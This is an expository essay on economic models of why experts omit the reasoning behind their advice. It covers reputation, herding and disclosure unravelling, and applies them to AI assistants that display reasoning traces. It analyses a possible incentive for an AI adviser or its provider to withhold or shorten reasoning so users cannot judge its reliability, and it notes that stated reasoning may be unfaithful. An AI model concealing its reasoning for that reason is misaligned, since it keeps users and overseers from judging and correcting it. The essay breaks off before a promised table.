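# Should an AI adviser show its reasoning when the reasoning reveals how competent it is?

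## Why would an adviser hesitate to explain its advice?

People who have to act on matters they understand poorly often ask an adviser who understands them better, such as a doctor, a fund manager or, increasingly, an AI assistant. The adviser can give a bare answer, meaning advice without any justification, or add a justification that helps the client judge the advice. Economists who study expert advice see a drawback to either choice. A bare answer is usually less useful, but a justification gives the client a way to find out how competent the adviser is. Competence here means how reliably an adviser's answers, or the conditions the adviser names, match what turns out to be right. An adviser whose income depends on seeming competent may therefore withhold its reasons, even if it has no wish to mislead anyone.

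Suppose a drug helps half of the patients with an illness and harms the other half. One doctor says "take the drug". Another says "take it only if this blood test is positive". A competent doctor knows which test identifies the patients the drug will help, and a patient who follows that test makes the right choice nine times in ten. An incompetent doctor names a test unrelated to the drug, so following it is no better than tossing a coin. Patients can't tell beforehand whether a doctor is competent, and they think either equally likely.

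A patient who simply takes the drug does the right thing half the time, whoever the doctor is, while one who follows the conditional advice does the right thing 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. But if the treatment goes badly, the patient who followed the conditional advice has some evidence against the doctor, who based the recommendation on the test. The patient who simply took the drug has no such evidence, because the same bad luck could have happened with any doctor. Davies (2022) formally models the doctor's choice between simple and conditional advice in *Why do experts give simple advice?*

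### Careers and herds

A doctor minds such evidence because it affects what others conclude about his or her ability, and so his or her future rewards. Economists call the influence of such considerations on present behaviour "career concerns". The idea goes back to *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999), which first circulated in 1982. It considers a worker whose ability is revealed only gradually, through performance. No contract ties the worker's pay to results, but employers set each period's wage by the output they expect, and they expect more from people whose past output was good. This "implicit contract" links today's performance to tomorrow's pay, so the worker has a reason to put in extra effort and look abler than the facts warrant. Employers understand this and discount what they see. *Career concerns incentives* (Koch et al., 2009) describes the worker as trapped,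 because the effort fools nobody but slacking would make the worker look worse than he or she really is. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) later corrected some errors in the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

Career concerns can lead people to work harder, but also to interfere with the evidence about their ability. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa showed in 1986 that a manager's choice of project affects what others can learn about the manager, so career concerns distort the choice. *Endogenous Vindication* (2025) applies this idea to expert advice, where the expert decides whether the client's project can go ahead. In that model, making the client's work on the project easier can, surprisingly, prevent the project, and with it any evaluation of the expert.

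*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models how career concerns affect managers' use of private information. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private signal, good or bad, about whether the investment will pay off. The signal is informative if the manager is "smart" and noise if the manager is "dumb", but neither manager knows which they are. Both care only about how smart the labour market thinks they are once the results are in. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes the key assumption as smart managers observing "a piece of the same truth". If both managers are smart, their signals agree, so disagreement reflects badly on both.

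A manager can have a strong incentive to copy another's decision. Suppose half of all managers are smart, a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and good and bad investments are equally common. The first manager declines to invest, and the second then receives a good signal. If the market assumed that each manager followed their own signal, the second manager could expect its final estimate of the chance that they are smart to be about 33% if they invest and about 56% if they also decline. Most of the difference comes from what Moreno de Barreda calls sharing the blame. A manager who is wrong alone drops to 13%, while one who is wrong along with the other drops only to 46%. So the second manager ignores the good signal and declines too. The market can work this out, so it learns nothing from the copied decision, and the manager's reputation stays at 50%. Copying protects the manager's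 reputation much as giving an answer without an explanation protects the doctor's.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the herding result mostly does not depend on a link between smart managers' signals, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. In an example where the signals are independent and 60% of investments are good, the first manager invests, which reveals a good signal. If the second manager has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, leaving a 60% chance that the investment is good. A manager who wants to look able wants to have been right, so the second manager invests too. This reason to copy disappears only when good and bad investments are equally common. The herding result therefore holds more widely than Scharfstein and Stein claimed, but not universally. In the model of *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational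 Herding*, decision makers with a high reputation herd less because they have more confidence in their own signals and a bad outcome does them less damage.

### What a result does to a reputation

How much a bad result should cost the doctor is a matter of arithmetic. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Multiply the probability it had before by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the overall probability of the evidence. The probability before the evidence is the prior belief, and the probability after it is the posterior belief. The patient's prior that the doctor is competent is 0.5. The conditional advice proves right with probability 0.9 if the doctor is competent and 0.7 overall, and proves wrong with probability 0.1 if the doctor is competent and 0.3 overall. So:

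- after right advice, the chance that the doctor is competent is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.64;
- after wrong advice, it is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.3, or about 0.17.

The possible fall is more than twice the possible rise, but it is less than half as likely. Weighted by their probabilities, the two posteriors average 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.17, which is 0.5 apart from rounding, the same as the prior. The average equals the prior for any numbers. The 0.7 cancels in the first product and the 0.3 in the second, leaving 0.45 for "competent and right" and 0.05 for "competent and wrong", which add up to the prior probability of "competent". This also makes sense without the arithmetic, because a patient who expected, on average, to think better of the doctor next month would already have reason to think better of the doctor today.

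Only somebody who shares the patient's prior would expect the patient's belief to stay the same on average. A doctor who knew he was competent would expect it to rise to about 0.60 on average, and one who knew he was incompetent would expect it to fall to about 0.40. Much of the theory avoids this complication by assuming that experts are as unsure of their own ability as everyone else is. That assumption is strong, but not absurd for a young analyst or for a doctor facing a new disease.

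Conditional advice can still matter to the doctor even though it leaves the patient's average belief unchanged. Let π be the probability the patient assigns to the doctor being competent, and let ψ(π) be the reputation payoff, meaning what the doctor gains from the patient holding that belief. A bare answer leaves π at 0.5, while conditional advice moves it to either 0.64 or 0.17. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread because beliefs become more variable but keep the same average. Whether the spread helps or hurts the doctor depends on the curvature of ψ.

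A payoff is concave if a fall in reputation reduces it more than an equal rise increases it. Suppose the doctor's future income is 100 times the square root of π. The bare answer then yields 70.7 for certain, and the conditional advice yields 68.4 on average, so the doctor loses 2.3 just by becoming easier to judge. An established specialist with a full practice and little to gain from further praise may be in roughly this position. A payoff is convex if the rise has the larger effect. If income is 100 times the square of π, the bare answer yields 25 and the conditional advice yields 29.8 on average. A newcomer who gets no work without a brilliant record, and so has little to lose, could be in this position. If the payoff is linear, the spread in reputation doesn't change the doctor's average income, and the doctor can think only of the patient.

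None of these calculations includes the condition's benefit to the patient. Most doctors also care about that benefit, and will accept some loss of reputation to give better advice. Whether they lose any reputation depends on the shape of ψ.

### What counts as a justification, and how it gives an adviser away

A justification is anything that comes with an answer and could help the client judge it. The doctor's blood test is one kind, a condition, and it changes the advice itself, because a patient who tests negative now doesn't take the drug. Evidence, such as a clinical trial the doctor cites or a source an AI assistant links to, doesn't change the recommendation, but gives the client grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

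Other forms of explanation concern how the adviser reached its answer. A reasoning trace is the text an AI model generates on the way to its answer, much like the notes a doctor makes while still undecided. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace written for the user, as a doctor might condense those notes in a letter to the patient. An after-the-fact explanation is an argument the adviser composes once it has settled on an answer. The argument can be good even if it played no part in the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, and all three forms can lack it. It matters to anyone judging the adviser, because an argument that played no part in producing this answer is a poor guide to how the adviser will produce the next one.

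A client can use an adviser's justification to judge its competence either before acting on the advice or afterwards. Before acting, a patient can check the explanation for mistakes or show it to a friend who is a nurse. Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century English judge, had the danger of such checks in mind when a new colonial governor asked him how to apply the law. According to an 1867 book about lawyers, cited in the quotation collection WIST (2021), Mansfield told him to decide promptly and never give reasons: "Your decisions may be right, but your reasons are sure to be wrong." If the governor had given reasons, his subjects could have found faults in them that same day, however the decision turned out.

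If a doctor has a 0.5 chance of being competent, and a patient finds a mistake in 10% of competent doctors' explanations and 50% of incompetent doctors', then finding no mistake raises that chance to 0.64 and finding one lowers it to 0.17. The patient gets this information in time to refuse the drug. But how much the patient learns depends on how well they can spot mistakes. A patient who finds "mistakes" equally often in good and bad explanations learns nothing about competence from reading them, and one who is easily impressed by fluent writing may be misled.

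Judging an adviser by the outcome takes less expertise. A patient who knows no medicine can still see whether going by the blood test worked. In Davies's model, the client can check beforehand that the condition is reasonable, but only the result is evidence of whether the expert is competent. But the result comes too late for the decision at hand and helps only with later ones. It may also never come. Camara and Dupuis (2023), cited in *Endogenous Vindication*, study an expert who avoids being judged by recommending that the client do nothing.

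Giving only an answer prevents people from inspecting the adviser's reasons, but they can still learn from the outcome except in special cases. The doctor who said "take the drug" was one such case. The outcome couldn't reveal the doctor's competence, because that advice works half the time whoever gives it. If doctors had instead run the test privately and told each patient yes or no, competent doctors would have been right more often, and patients could have identified the incompetent ones by tracking results. Much of what people ask of AI assistants is like this second case. A wrong date or a program that crashes counts against the assistant whether or not it gave reasons.

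When users learn how reliable an AI assistant is, they may gain little while its provider loses a lot of use. Suppose an assistant takes the doctor's place, with the same numbers, and the user has an alternative that is right 60% of the time. The assistant looks better at first, at 70%. If its first piece of conditional advice proves wrong, the user's estimate of its accuracy falls to about 57%, and the user should switch to the alternative. If the advice proves right, the estimate rises to about 76% and the user stays. On average, learning raises the user's expected accuracy on the next question only from 70% to 71%, but it cuts the chance that the user brings that question to the assistant from 100% to 70%. The balance would differ with other numbers, and a user who began with too low an opinion of the assistant might come to use it more. It is also not obvious that a model has a career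 to protect in the way a doctor has, or that people reading an AI's reasoning draw the inferences that Bayes' rule recommends. But a company that earns money from use and decides how much reasoning to display has at least a possible motive to display less than its users would want.

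## When does an expert gain by leaving out the condition behind the advice?

A doctor can protect his reputation by saying only "take the drug," but his advice is better if he also names the blood test it depends on. Davies combines both effects in one calculation to find out when an expert who wants the client to do well will still leave out the condition. The motivating case is the early COVID-19 pandemic. Health officials could tell everyone to get vaccinated, or they could make the advice depend on, for example, whether a person had a weakened immune system. Conditions would have tailored the advice, but the science was unsettled, so officials who gave precise advice risked getting the specifics wrong.

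### The model

An expert (he) advises a client (she) on whether to take an action that is equally likely to be good or bad. He may also name a condition under which she should take it. Davies calls advice without the condition the "simple rule" and advice with it the "complex rule". They correspond to the bare answer and the conditional advice in the doctor example.

The condition predicts whether the action is good only if the expert is competent. The covariance σ measures how well it predicts. It is the probability that the condition holds and the action is good, minus what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients test positive and that the drug would help 50 of them all. If the test result were unrelated to whether the drug helps, about 25 patients would both test positive and benefit. With a competent doctor's test, 45 would, so σ is 0.45 −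 0.25 = 0.2. The table shows all 100 patients.

| | Competent: drug helps | Competent: drug harms | Incompetent: drug helps | Incompetent: drug harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Test negative | 5 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

Following a competent doctor's test leads to the right decision for 90 patients, the 45 who test positive and benefit and the 45 who test negative and avoid harm. Following an incompetent doctor's test leads to the right decision for 50. In general, a competent expert's conditional advice is right with probability 0.5 + 2σ. σ is doubled because each extra patient the test correctly marks as positive leaves one more that it correctly marks as negative. When σ is 0.25, its largest possible value, a competent expert is never wrong.

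Neither the expert nor the client knows whether he is competent. They share a prior belief, π0, that he is. This keeps the model simple, because an expert who knew his own competence would also have to consider what his choice of advice revealed about it. Events then run as follows:

1. The expert gives a bare answer or conditional advice.
2. A client who received a bare answer takes the action. One who received conditional advice finds out whether the condition holds and acts accordingly.
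3. Both see whether she did the right thing, and both update their belief about his competence.
4. Both receive their payoffs.

After a bare answer the belief stays at π0, as in the doctor example. After conditional advice, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of

- (1 + 4σ)π0 / (1 + 4σπ0) if the advice proved right;
- (1 − 4σ)π0 / (1 − 4σπ0) if it proved wrong.

With σ = 0.2 and π0 = 0.5, these are the doctor's two posteriors from before, 0.643 and 0.167.

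The client wants only to make the correct decision. The expert receives 1 if she does. He also receives a reputation payoff ψ(π), where π is the belief about his competence at the end. So a reputation payoff of 1 matters as much to the expert as one client making one correct decision.

### The price of being judged

Stating the condition raises the client's chance of acting correctly from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2σπ0. The gain is 2σπ0 and not 2σ because the condition helps only if the expert turns out to be competent. Against this the expert sets the expected loss in reputation payoff. Proposition 1 of Davies compares the two. The expert states the condition if and only if

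2σπ0 ≥ ψ(π0) − E[ψ(π1)],

where π1 is the posterior after conditional advice and E[ψ(π1)] is the reputation payoff he expects from it.

The expert leaves out the condition only if ψ is concave and the loss in reputation from stating it exceeds the gain in accuracy. If ψ is linear or convex, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so he always states the condition.

Suppose ψ(π) = w√π, where w is what the expert would receive if everyone were certain of his competence. With σ = 0.2 and π0 = 0.5, the accuracy gain is 0.2 and the loss from being judged is about 0.023w, which is the doctor's loss of 2.3 when w is 100. The expert leaves the condition out once w exceeds about 8.6, even though he cares about the client. At w = 10, leaving it out raises his total payoff by only about 0.03 but lowers her chance of acting correctly by 0.2.

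The cut-off depends on how predictive the condition is and on how likely the expert is to be competent. The expert states the condition if w is below the cut-off shown. Davies gives the cut-off of 3.07 for σ = 0.2 and π0 = 0.25, and the others come from the same formula.

| Condition, if the expert is competent | π0 = 0.25 | π0 = 0.5 | π0 = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time (σ = 0.1) | 8.3 | 25.6 | 121 |
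| Right 90% of the time (σ = 0.2) | 3.07 | 8.6 | 34 |
| Always right (σ = 0.25) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.7 |

Experts of doubtful competence are the first to stop explaining. Their conditions are less likely to help anyone, so leaving them out loses less accuracy. These experts also have low values of π, where the square root curves most sharply. This ranking depends on the square-root payoff and need not hold for others. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, find the opposite, with more reputable experts playing safer, when the penalty for a visible failure grows fast enough with reputation.

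Davies argues that a w of 3 or 9 is realistic if w stands for the value of staying employed, since an expert who keeps the job can go on helping clients. If he will advise ten more times and discounts each period by 5%, the future accuracy payoffs are worth 7.62 times the present one. That is enough to make the expert with π0 = 0.25 and σ = 0.2 leave out the condition, but not quite enough for the one with π0 = 0.5. Even an endless career at the same discount rate would be worth only 19 times the present payoff, well short of the 34 needed at π0 = 0.75. In the model, then, a wish to help future clients is enough to make some experts leave out the condition, but the better regarded ones would also have to care about pay or status.

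### Better conditions and worse clients

The cut-offs fall down the table, so an expert may state a mediocre condition but not a good one. Suppose π0 is 0.5 and w is 15. If the condition is right 70% of the time for a competent expert, stating it brings an accuracy gain of 0.1 and a reputational loss of about 0.06, so he states it. If it is right 90% of the time, the gain doubles to 0.2 but the loss rises sixfold, to about 0.35, so he leaves it out. The client is therefore right 60% of the time when the expert has the mediocre condition, but only 50% of the time when he has the better one and withholds it.

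The reputational loss rises so fast because a failure is stronger evidence of incompetence when competent experts seldom fail. A wrong outcome lowers the belief in the expert's competence from 0.5 to 0.375 with the mediocre condition, and to 0.167 with the good one. For small values of σ, the accuracy gain grows in proportion to σ, while the reputational loss grows roughly with its square. So an expert whose payoff has no jumps or kinks will always state a condition that is weak enough. When reputation matters little to him, which in this example means w is below about 5, he has more reason to state the good condition than the mediocre one.

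In an extension of the model where the client can make mistakes in applying the condition, Davies finds that these mistakes can make the expert more forthcoming. If a patient misreads the test a quarter of the time, a competent doctor's advice leads her to the right choice 70% of the time instead of 90%. This has the same effect as lowering σ from 0.2 to 0.1. In general, an error rate of e multiplies σ by 1 − 2e. The doctor loses less when things go wrong because the patient may be at fault.

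At w = 15, a client who errs 13% of the time does better than one who never errs. The expert gives the client who never errs a bare answer, and that client is right half the time. The client who errs gets the condition, and she is right about 65% of the time even with her mistakes. The expert is willing to give her the condition because her mistakes partly hide how competent the expert is.

But it protects him only if she allows for her own mistakes when she judges him. Suppose she misreads the test a quarter of the time and doesn't realise it. She then draws the same conclusions from success and failure as a client who never errs, but she sees failure 40% of the time instead of 30%. As a result, her average belief that the expert is competent falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. He then gives a bare answer at much lower values of w, with the threshold dropping from 8.6 to about 1.6.

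### Keeping the job

Reputation often matters because somebody has to decide whether to use the expert again. Davies considers an expert who earns a wage w if the belief in his competence ends at or above a threshold, and nothing otherwise. The threshold might be the chance that a newly hired replacement would be competent. This payoff is a single step, neither concave nor convex, and what the expert does depends on whether the belief starts below the threshold.

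Let the threshold be 0.5 and σ be 0.2.

| Prior belief in the expert's competence | What conditional advice does to his job | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | He loses it even if the advice proves right | States the condition |
| 0.36 to just under 0.5 | He keeps it only if the advice proves right, and a bare answer would lose it for certain | States the condition |
| 0.5 to just under 0.83 | He loses it if the advice proves wrong, and a bare answer would keep it for certain | Leaves the condition out if the wage is high enough |
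| 0.83 or more | He keeps it even if the advice proves wrong | States the condition |

Only an expert at or somewhat above the threshold gains by leaving out the condition. This range is narrower when the condition is less predictive, because such a condition can do less damage. If σ is 0.1, an expert can't lose his job over one failure once the prior reaches 0.625.

For an expert exactly at the threshold, with π0 = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, conditional advice raises accuracy by 0.2 but carries a 30% chance of losing the wage w. He leaves out the condition if 0.3w is more than 0.2, which means a wage above about 0.67, or two-thirds of what one client's correct decision is worth to him. Almost any job worth having would exceed that. The general cut-off is 4σπ0 / (1 − 4σπ0). Under the square-root payoff, where he loses standing gradually, the same expert kept explaining until w reached 8.6, so he leaves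 out the condition at a much lower wage when he could lose the whole job.

The effect of a better condition also reverses. For this expert, the cut-off rises from 0.25 when σ is 0.1 to 0.67 when σ is 0.2, and to 1 when a competent expert is never wrong. He loses his whole wage after any failure, however damning, so he cares only about how often he will fail, and he fails less often under better conditions. Whether experts hide their best or worst conditions therefore depends on how employers punish failure, which the general argument about concave payoffs does not cover.

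The client can get him to state the condition by paying a wage below the cut-off. Davies shows that if she can't change the wage, she can move the threshold instead. Lowering it to 0.167 guarantees that she will re-hire him even after a failure, and raising it above 0.643 guarantees that she won't, even after a success. In both cases his advice can no longer affect his job, so he may as well give the best advice he has.

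Both guarantees prevent the client from acting on what she learns about the expert. Suppose that a replacement would be competent with probability 0.5 and would also state his condition. If she keeps an expert who has just failed, she will be right on the next decision 57% of the time, instead of 70% with a replacement. If she replaces one who has just succeeded, she will be right 70% of the time instead of 76%. In either case she will want to break her promise, and an expert who foresees this will leave out the condition after all.

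*Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions* (Aghion and Jackson, 2014) studies a closely related problem over many periods. A leader chooses between a safe action, which reveals nothing about competence, and a risky one, which does. Nobody knows at the start whether the leader is competent, and the employer can influence the leader only through the threat of dismissal. If the employer can commit in advance, the best policies use either a "carrot" or a "stick". The carrot is tenure, often after a period of probation, and resembles the guarantee of re-hiring. The stick is to dismiss leaders who fail, along with a random selection of those who played safe. In the two-period version, the carrot is better if replacing a leader costs a lot, and the stick is better if it costs little.

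Under the stick, a leader who played safe keeps his job with the same probability that a risky action would have succeeded. For the expert with π0 = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, this means the client re-hires him 70% of the time after a bare answer, always after conditional advice that proves right, and never after conditional advice that proves wrong. His chance of keeping the job is then 70% whatever he says, so he states the condition because it benefits the client. She can also keep the experts who succeed and replace those who fail, which neither guarantee allows.

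The client could go further and refuse to re-hire anyone who gives a bare answer. Punishing a leader for every safe choice would be a mistake, because playing safe is sometimes right, but in Davies's model a bare answer never serves the client better than one that includes the condition. The threshold rule excludes this remedy only because it bases re-hiring on the client's belief in the expert's competence, which a bare answer doesn't change. A client who can see what kind of advice she is getting, and who knows that a condition exists, doesn't have to limit herself to that rule.

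All these policies require the client to keep her word. Aghion and Jackson find that when the employer can't commit, leaders facing re-election play safe to avoid being found out, and the result can be worse than replacing the leader every period. A term limit helps for the same reason as the client's promise never to re-hire, since a leader who has to leave anyway has no job to protect. It is also harder to go back on than a promise, because everyone knows the rule.

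Payments could also help. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that the cheapest way to encourage a cautious adviser is to compensate him after a failure rather than pay a bonus for success. This result relies on the adviser having private information about the project's chance of success, because bonuses then go mostly to confident advisers who would have recommended the project anyway. An expert without such information, like the one here, would respond equally to either payment at the same expected cost.

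### How much the assumptions matter

In the model, the client can verify how predictive the condition would be if the expert were competent, but not whether it predicts anything. Davies compares her to someone who reads the scientific literature behind an expert's hypothesis but lacks the skill to tell whether the hypothesis is true. Without her check, the expert could easily exaggerate to make conditional advice look better than it is.

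The paper describes the assumption as intentionally unrealistic, because people rely on health agencies partly to avoid reading virology. Relaxing it could change the results in either direction. An expert might add a worthless condition that sounded impressive if the client understood too little to rule it out. A client who understood more could reject a bad condition before acting on it, and would then learn about the expert without suffering the bad outcome.

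In the model, the client judges the expert only by the outcome. If the outcome never becomes known, stating the condition carries no reputational risk, and the expert should state it whatever the shape of his payoff. Experts should therefore state conditions more freely when the results of their advice take decades to appear than when clients will know them within days. This prediction could be checked against what experts do.

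The client also doesn't know which conditions the expert has left out. If a patient does badly after being told just to take the drug, she can't complain that the doctor should have ordered a blood test, because she has never heard of the test. Davies acknowledges that this became less true during the pandemic, as people shared scientific findings and their own experiences of vaccination. Leaving out a condition therefore protects the expert less as clients become familiar with the subject. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies gets no protection, since most patients know that he should have asked.

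The even prior also makes the condition look more useful than it often is. Suppose that the drug helps 80% of patients, that 80% test positive, and that the doctor is as likely to be competent as not. "Take the drug" is then right 80% of the time. An incompetent doctor's test result is unrelated to whether the drug will help, so it is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If a competent doctor's test is right 90% of the time, conditional advice from a doctor of unknown competence is right 79% of the time on average, and the patient is slightly better off with the bare answer. So when an action is good for most people, as vaccination often is, simple advice is weak evidence that the adviser fears for his reputation.

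There are other reasons it is weak evidence. The model assumes that the expert wants what the client wants, which excludes experts with something to sell. *A Theory of One-Size-Fits-All Recommendations* (Levit and Tsoy, 2022) shows that giving everyone the same recommendation can increase an expert's influence by concealing his conflict of interest. An expert may also simplify to spare the client mental effort. Davies finds that explanation unsatisfying because it could account for any amount of missing detail, given the right assumption about how much effort the detail would take. The model is designed to show that experts may simplify even when detail takes the client no effort.

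The objection also has some force against the reputational explanation, because nobody can observe ψ directly, and a large enough w with enough curvature would account for many omitted conditions. But the model predicts, as an explanation based on the client's effort does not, that an expert will add conditions when he advises anonymously or is about to retire, even though the client finds them just as tiring to read. Comparing the same experts with and without a reputation at stake would help to distinguish the two explanations.

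Davies reports no such test. The paper is pure theory, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. It is also still a working paper. RePEc's *Benjamin Davies*, a page in a bibliographic database of economics, lists only the 2022 version and no journal publication. Because the mathematics is easy to check, the lack of a journal publication matters less for the results than for whether real experts behave this way.

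There is better evidence that explanations help the people who receive them. *How Mechanistic Explanations Reshape Learning and Behavior* (Sankar, Dulin and colleagues, including Davies, 2026) reports a field experiment on fertiliser choice in eastern Uganda. According to *Improving Smallholder Farmer Response to Agricultural Demonstrations*, a summary on Farms.com, the randomised trial involved 797 tomato farmers, and some demonstrations of fertiliser included an explanation of why it works. Farmers who received the explanation earned 9% higher profits in a simulated task that required them to adapt their choice of fertiliser, and their real yields were 14% higher. The explanation helped farmers apply a general lesson to circumstances the demonstration hadn't covered. Stating a condition for acting serves a similar purpose, although it isn't the same as explaining a mechanism. These results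 bear on the accuracy gain, the left-hand side of Proposition 1, but they don't show what the person giving such an explanation loses by it.

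## What does a client conclude from an expert's silence?

In Davies's main model, an answer without reasons doesn't change the client's opinion of the expert. Real clients may be more suspicious. A patient who hears only "take the drug" may wonder why the doctor gave no reason, and think less of him for it. A bare answer would then protect the doctor's reputation less than it seems to. Economists have studied this kind of suspicion since about 1980, mostly toward sellers and firms, and found that in the simplest case silence protects nobody.

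### How silence gives people away

Suppose every doctor has an audited record showing that he is right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, and patients think the three rates are equally likely. A doctor can show his record or keep it private, but he can't forge it. Patients pay one dollar for each percentage point of accuracy they expect.

If no doctor shows his record, patients expect 70%, the average, and pay $70. The 90% doctor can earn $90 by showing his record, so he does. A doctor who shows nothing must now be one of the other two, so patients expect 60% and pay $60. The 70% doctor can earn $70 by showing his record, so he does too. That leaves only the 50% doctor, whom patients can now identify whether or not he shows his record. Economists call this unravelling.

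Milgrom (1981) proves a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product, and he can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour, he reveals everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman's 1980 paper on warranties.

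The proof uses the same averaging property that applies to a doctor's reputation. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he conceals something only if the buyer will then rate the product at least as highly as she would if she knew the truth. But a buyer who understands how salesmen behave can't overrate products on average. If concealment made her overrate one product, she would have to underrate another, and that product's salesman would reveal everything instead. So concealment can't make her overrate any product.

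In this equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Milgrom also describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom rejects this one as unnatural because a buyer who did receive precise information would want to use it.

Scepticism still helps a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. For this case, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a laboratory study of partial disclosure, gives the example of a firm that sells in Boston and New York but shows investors only its New York results. An investor who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would conclude that Boston had done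 no better than New York.

### What stops the unravelling

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell whether the salesman has reported everything he knows. He suggested relaxing this assumption but did not pursue it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the earnings. Dye's answer, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that a manager may have no information and cannot prove that he has none.

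Suppose that half of all doctors have never been audited, that patients can't tell which, and that unaudited doctors are right 70% of the time on average. Doctors with a 90% or 70% record still show it, but the 50% doctor now keeps quiet. For every silent doctor with a bad record there are three with no record, so patients expect a silent doctor to be right 65% of the time. The bad doctor earns $15 more than he would by showing his record, and unaudited doctors each earn $5 less than they would if patients knew they had no record. If only one doctor in ten is unaudited, a silent doctor earns $55, so the bad doctor still gains $5 by hiding his record.

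Smith shows that, in general, senders conceal some news as long as there is any chance that a sender knows nothing. They conceal only below-average news, and they conceal more of it as that chance rises. Doubt about how much a witness knows can protect the witness in the same way. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses Alberto Gonzales, the former US attorney general, whose motives were still unclear some ten years after the episode it describes. Listeners had to judge how much he knew as well as what had happened.

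This protection works only if ignorance is believable. Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug companies better than it suits earnings forecasts, because investors can't predict when trial results will arrive, whereas a firm must know something about its own earnings. A doctor who is asked why he recommends a drug is closer to the earnings case. He might have no audited record, but he can hardly claim to have had no reason.

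Unravelling can also stop because disclosure is expensive. *Random Disclosure Costs* shows that a cost has this effect only if it is large enough to outweigh the benefit of disclosing.<br>

Suppose that showing a record costs a doctor $15. Two outcomes are then stable:

- The 90% and 70% doctors show their records and keep $75 and $55, while the silent 50% doctor earns $50.
- Only the 90% doctor shows his record and keeps $75, while the two silent doctors earn $60 each.

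The 70% doctor earns $55 if he shows his record. If he stays silent, he earns $50 when patients expect him to show it and $60 when they don't, so he does what they expect in both cases. No doctor is worse off when patients expect less disclosure, and two of the three are better off. Smith proves that this ranking holds whenever a fixed cost of disclosure produces two such equilibria. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) likewise finds that equilibria with partial disclosure can exist alongside full disclosure, and that managers may prefer them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broader class of disclosure games and finds equilibria that range from revealing everything to revealing nothing.

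Silence can also last because the client has few choices. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) models a receiver who picks from a short list of actions. Suppose patients pay a fixed fee and decide only whether to keep their doctor, and they keep any doctor they expect to be right at least 65% of the time. If all three doctors stay silent, patients expect each to be right 70% of the time and keep them all. The doctor who is right 90% of the time gains nothing by proving it, because his patients already keep him and his fee is fixed. He is like Davies's expert who keeps his job as long as the belief in his competence stays above a threshold.

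### When the expert knows how good he is

Unravelling starts with someone who knows that he is better than average and can prove it. In Davies's main model, no expert knows whether he is competent, so competent and incompetent experts make the same choice, and the client can't tell from a bare answer which kind she has. An expert also can't prove his competence by naming a condition, as a doctor can by showing an audited record, because only the outcome tests the condition.

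Davies also considers an expert who knows his own competence when the client doesn't. The expert's choice between a bare answer and conditional advice could then itself reveal something about his competence. Davies analyses this case mainly with the all-or-nothing wage w, and sets the threshold for keeping the job equal to the client's prior.

Davies finds no equilibrium in which competent experts always state a condition and incompetent experts always give a bare answer, or the reverse. If only competent experts stated a condition, the client would treat any condition as proof of competence, so incompetent experts would state one too. The same would happen if only competent experts gave bare answers. Davies concludes that incompetent experts copy competent ones, so the client learns nothing from the choice, though she may still learn from the outcome.

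Unless a competent expert's condition is perfect, the game has no equilibrium when w exceeds 4σ/(1 − 4σ), so the model makes no prediction there. If σ is 0.1, so that a competent expert's conditional advice is right 70% of the time, this limit is about 0.67. Davies reads the lack of an equilibrium as support for the main model's conclusion that experts state conditions only if they have little reputation to lose.

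But the result depends on how Davies tests whether an expert would change his behaviour. The usual method holds the client's interpretation fixed. The client has some idea of what each kind of expert does, and she sees whether this expert states a condition. She can't see his plan, so changing it can't change what she takes a condition, or its absence, to mean.

In Davies's proof, the client's interpretation changes whenever an expert's plan does. Suppose σ is 0.1, w is 1 and both kinds of expert state their conditions. If the competent expert switches to bare answers, the client immediately treats bare answers as a sign of competence, as if someone had told her about the switch. He is then certain to keep his job, so he gains by switching. The incompetent expert follows him, which gives the competent one a reason to go back to stating the condition, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

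This method even undermines the finding that incompetent experts copy competent ones exactly. By Davies's own formulas, if competent experts always state a condition, an incompetent expert earns 1.0 by always stating one but 1.1 by stating one 60% of the time. Stating conditions less often makes each one more credible, but only because the client somehow knows how often the expert planned to state them.

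Under the usual method, incompetent experts again copy competent ones in equilibrium, giving bare answers just as often. If they gave bare answers more often than competent experts, a bare answer would lose them the job, so they would state conditions instead. If they gave bare answers less often, a bare answer would get them the job, so they would stop stating conditions.

The usual method also gives equilibria in cases where Davies finds none. The table applies that method to Davies's payoffs with σ = 0.1, w = 1 and the threshold equal to the prior. This calculation is not in Davies's paper.

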